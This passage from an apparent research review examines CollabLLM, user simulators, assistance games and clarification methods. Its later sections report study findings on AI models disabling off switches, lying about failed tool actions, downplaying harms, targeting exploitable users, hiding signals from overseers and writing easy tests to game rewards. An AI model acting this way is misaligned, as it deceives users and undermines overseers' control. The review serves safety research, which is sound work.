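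Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by rewarding single replies to real conversation histories. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-player, winning between 57% and 63% of comparisons, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favors this method because it also tests single replies to real histories, so an assistant can't benefit from asking a clarifying question. Even so, the result suggests that the advantage of training on whole conversations depends on who plays the user.

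Suh and colleagues' experiment was not a replication of CollabLLM. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which is less than half the size of CollabLLM's Llama, and used GRPO instead of DPO or PPO. Two judges graded the helpfulness of each finished conversation. The reward did not check the final result against a reference solution, penalize length or score interactivity separately, and it did not compare alternative replies by simulating what followed each one. A model trained with CollabLLM's reward might learn something useful from a role-playing user that a model trained with this simpler reward would not.

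The other study also had people compare replies, but they chose before seeing how the conversation would continue, which could favor a finished draft over a clarifying question. In CollabLLM's study, people gave their final ratings after working with one assistant throughout the conversation.

The experiment still weakens the inference from CollabLLM's simulated results to real users. It gave its simulated user nearly the same instructions as CollabLLM's, and found large gains in simulation but no detectable gain with people. The argument that the method helps people therefore rests mostly on CollabLLM's own human study, where its advantages were small. An obvious next experiment is to train with CollabLLM's reward and a simulator fine-tuned on real messages.

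### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, help explain why gains in simulation may not carry over to real users. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same customer-service agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate with it matched the results from the human participants. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind CollabLLM's simulated user, scored 72.1, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

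The simulators were generally more polite and cooperative than people and gave more information at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Part of this criticism applies less to CollabLLM, because its prompt tells the simulated user to start vaguely and make mistakes. But that user still supplies the necessary details whenever the assistant asks, while a real customer may be impatient, misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

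Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning on human data does not always produce a good user simulator. Four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound more human scored only 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, like Suh and colleagues' simulator, and sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent also completed fewer tasks with these four models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour. A simulator trained on open-ended chats may work well for simulating someone writing a blog post but poorly for simulating a customer with an order number and a specific complaint.

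## CollabLLM and the theory of helping someone whose goal is unknown

CollabLLM trains an assistant to help a simulated user whose goal it cannot see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, had already described this situation mathematically. It defined a game in which a robot helps a human without knowing at first what the human wants. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

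### Why uncertainty leads to questions

At each step of the game, the human and the robot see the state of the world, $s$, and choose actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both then receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both players start out knowing how likely each possible value is. The best pair of strategies earns the highest expected total reward.

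The human and the robot share the reward, so the robot benefits from learning $\theta$ and the human benefits from teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth slightly more than one of each, 1.02 compared with 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a stronger preference than the human has and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

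A clarifying question works the same way from the robot's side. It takes a little time and improves the robot's belief about $\theta$, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value. The robot can play optimally using only this belief and the current state.

Accepting correction follows from similar reasoning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If $U$ is the action's value to the human, and the human knows $U$ and chooses rationally, then

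$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting for the human's decision, and the right side is the value of the better of acting at once and switching off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, but waiting is worth 1.5 because the human blocks the action when it would do harm.

This result matters to alignment researchers because a system that is certain of its objective has no such reason to accept shutdown, which would only prevent it from achieving the objective. But the result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later extension, proves that when the human and the AI each see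 only part of the situation, the AI can have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

### From Minecraft to chat

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF discourages this useful uncertainty. Like Wu and colleagues, they blame the practice of rewarding replies one at a time. They add that RLHF can reward deception, because a reply that fools the rater scores as high as one that helps. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user wants, not on the rating the user gives.

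Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in a version of Minecraft where a human builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The best version of PPO, one of the algorithms used in CollabLLM, built only 7% of the house. They then developed AssistanceZero, which trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and uses those predictions to search for good moves. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

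Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. But the study did not test the argument about RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues trained no RLHF assistant for comparison because they thought Minecraft moves were too hard to judge in isolation.

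For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating messages as actions and written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For coding, hidden tests could replace the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues left this to future work, but CollabLLM, published at the same conference, already used a very similar setup.

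### CollabLLM as an assistance game

The analysis below of how closely CollabLLM fits the theory is this report's own. Wu and colleagues do not present their method as an assistance game.

| Assistance game | Closest counterpart in CollabLLM |
|---|---|
| What the human wants ($\theta$) | The user's goal ($g$), with a reference solution |
| Starting probabilities of different goals | The mix of articles and problems in the training data |
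| State of the world | The conversation so far |
| Human's strategy | GPT-4o-mini following a fixed prompt |
| Shared reward | Task score, length penalty and judge's score |
| Long-term value of an action | MR, estimated from three short simulated futures |

Fixing the human's strategy reduces the game to finding the best assistant for that particular human. CollabLLM therefore trains an assistant to work well with the user that GPT-4o-mini simulates. This fits Suh and colleagues' finding that changing the simulated user can change whether training helps real people.

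The clearest difference is that CollabLLM has no explicit belief about the goal. In an assistance game, the value of a reply is its average over the goals the user might have:

$$Q(m_j \mid t^h_j) = \sum_g b(g \mid t^h_j)\,\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g)$$

Here $b$ is the probability of each goal given the conversation. CollabLLM never calculates this average. It scores each reply against the simulated user's actual goal, so a lucky guess can score higher than a sensible question. Lucky and unlucky guesses should roughly cancel out over many conversations, and the model may learn to act as if it had weighed the possible goals. But developers have no explicit $b$ to inspect, so they can't easily tell whether the model asked a question because it was uncertain or because questions usually score well.

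Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed in Minecraft because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards. CollabLLM's training has the same difficulty, but it starts with a language model that can already predict a lot about what people tend to want, which probably makes the task much easier.

CollabLLM also looks only two turns ahead, whereas a question about the structure of a long report may not prove useful until much later.

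CollabLLM also defines goals more narrowly than an assistance game, in which $\theta$ can represent a user who would be equally happy with several different articles. CollabLLM's writing task compares the result with one existing article, so a different article can score badly even if the user would like it just as much. Both approaches assume that the goal stays fixed, although people often work out what they want while they write.

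Another difference is that CollabLLM uses a judge's score for interactivity, which is not the user's own reward. The judge can reward a question even if the answer doesn't help, which an assistance game would not do. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained to imitate people in conversation. They learned to get better scores from a small judge model by adding superfluous clarifying questions, among other tricks. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

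CollabLLM gives the model practice at accepting corrections, because the simulated user objects to mistakes and the model can score better by fixing them. But Wu and colleagues don't report testing whether the model stops asking questions when a user tells it to get on with the task, or abandons its plan when the user wants something else, which would be the closest conversational equivalents of the off switch.

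### Calculating whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make the assistant's belief about the user's goal explicit. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the guesses and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks the best question only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of reading and answering it.

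In the earlier example, a user wants a list of names cleaned up. Suppose the right code is worth 1 and the wrong code 0. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants duplicates removed, writing code immediately has an expected value of 0.5. A question that settles the matter raises this to 1, so it is worth asking if the inconvenience of asking counts for less than 0.5. If the assistant is 95% sure what the user wants, the question can add only 0.05.

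REVOIR can also take into account that the user may correct a wrong answer. In a test on ambiguous factual questions where users could correct answers afterwards, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall than the other methods. This supports the common-sense view that a quick draft is sometimes better than a question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% for the first group and 49.5% for the second, so the examples accounted for about half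 of its advantage. The difference in the number of questions is less surprising because the fine-tuned model had not learned to limit them.

Reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering, did not solve the problem by reasoning for longer. On the ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

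The REVOIR experiments used only simulated users and did not compare REVOIR with CollabLLM. REVOIR looks only one question ahead and must run simulations before every reply, while CollabLLM runs its simulations during training. The results show that explicitly weighing a question's value can work well, but not that it would serve real users better than CollabLLM.

CollabLLM's training also sets a single price for the user's time, although a driver using voice controls and someone at a desk may have very different preferences. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the prompt. Their reward is

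$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot \text{questions} - \beta \cdot \text{words}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the costs of each question and each word in the final answer. The model sees both costs and can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once or ask a question. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, Berant and colleagues choose the approach that works best on average across the possible meanings of a request.

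As the penalty for asking a question rose from 0 to 2 and then 20, the trained nine-billion-parameter Gemma model asked questions in 55%, 43% and 18% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties in a prompt but no special training, asked more often as they rose, in 24%, 34% and then 50% of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but its rate fell only from 34% to 22%. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. These tests used simulated users and allowed at most one clarifying question, so they provide little evidence about how to manage a long collaboration.

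### Rewarding influence over the user

A reward that includes later turns gives the assistant credit for what the user does next, such as answering a useful question. The main safety objection to training methods like CollabLLM is that the assistant might also get credit when the user lowers their expectations, accepts poor work or keeps talking longer than necessary.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how such training can go wrong when the reward is the user's approval. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant's tool for booking trips failed, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation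 assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate later replies more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The assistant learned to encourage these users and leave out the risks.

In a further experiment, even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the assistant learned to recognise those users and behave normally with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Filtering out bad conversations with an LLM judge helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

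*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a model can learn a series of actions that earns a high reward by undermining the measure of success. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that bad programs could pass. MONA prevents this by rewarding each step on its own, with no credit for later rewards. To account for long-term effects, an overseer judges whether each step looks useful for what comes later. The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

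In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, before a decision on each loan. They scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, much as MR scores a reply by simulating what follows. The summariser learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. They conclude that the overseer's approval should depend on whether a step seems sensible, not on its simulated or real consequences.

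An assistant trained with MONA could still learn to ask questions if the overseer recognised good ones, but it would not discover useful strategies whose value the overseer failed to see. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

Looking ahead can also make a model more honest. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers gave ratings before seeing how their purchases turned out, satisfaction rose during training but the purchases became less suitable. One assistant trained this way falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. An assistant trained on ratings given after customers saw a simulated outcome correctly said that none of the televisions did. The assistants trained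 with simulated outcomes also did better in a study with real people.

Farquhar and colleagues respond that this approach addresses deception in a single reply but still allows manipulation over several steps. The two findings are compatible, because seeing the outcome helps when the outcome is harder to fake than a good impression, but causes problems when the model can influence how the outcome is measured. Returning to single-turn rewards would not remove the danger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how ordinary preference training can teach models to agree with users' mistakes.

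CollabLLM is better protected than the systems in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Its task score compares the result with a reference that the assistant cannot change, so persuading the simulated user to accept broken code does not improve that score. The length penalty discourages needless conversation. Because the window is short, the assistant also gets no credit for bringing a user back the next day.

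These protections have gaps. On the writing task, interactivity varied far more than the task score when Wu and colleagues compared rewards, so the judge's opinion may have had more influence on what the model learned. On the mathematics task, even the trained model's average conversation was long enough to reach the maximum length penalty. A two-turn window is also long enough for manipulation, since the booking and smoking conversations lasted two turns and the programming and loan tasks had two steps.

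The assistant might also learn to exploit quirks of the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with two versions of the same simulator, one with very predictable replies and one with more varied ones. Training with the predictable user produced higher rewards but made the agent worse at its actual tasks.

Wu and colleagues do not measure manipulation or attempts to prolong a conversation. The shorter completion times in their human study are mildly reassuring, although the study set a minimum number of exchanges. Researchers could test for these problems more directly by comparing a model's conversations before and after CollabLLM training, using criteria from existing work. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) includes excessive follow-up questions in a category of manipulative design called "interaction padding". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides instructions for an LLM judge to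 detect tactics such as cliffhangers and deliberately withheld information.

The danger would be greater if a company kept the look-ahead but replaced the length penalty with a reward for engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it examined, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model rewarded for longer conversations might learn to express or encourage romantic interest.

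On safety, Wu and colleagues argue that research on fully automated AI neglects the human oversight that could catch false statements, bias and unsafe language. They say that in areas such as medicine, an uncertain model should ask an expert for confirmation, which current models rarely do. This resembles the reasoning behind the off-switch game, where uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let a person decide.

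CollabLLM supports only part of that case. It trains a model to ask what a user wants, but a medical assistant must also recognise when its own facts or judgement may be wrong. CollabLLM's simulated user is also designed to make mistakes, so it represents an expert poorly. Even on the simpler task of spotting ambiguous questions, the trained model failed to ask for clarification almost half the time. A direct test of the safety case would be to give the model medical questions it often gets wrong, make an expert available, and measure whether it asks for help more often on those questions than on ones it gets right.
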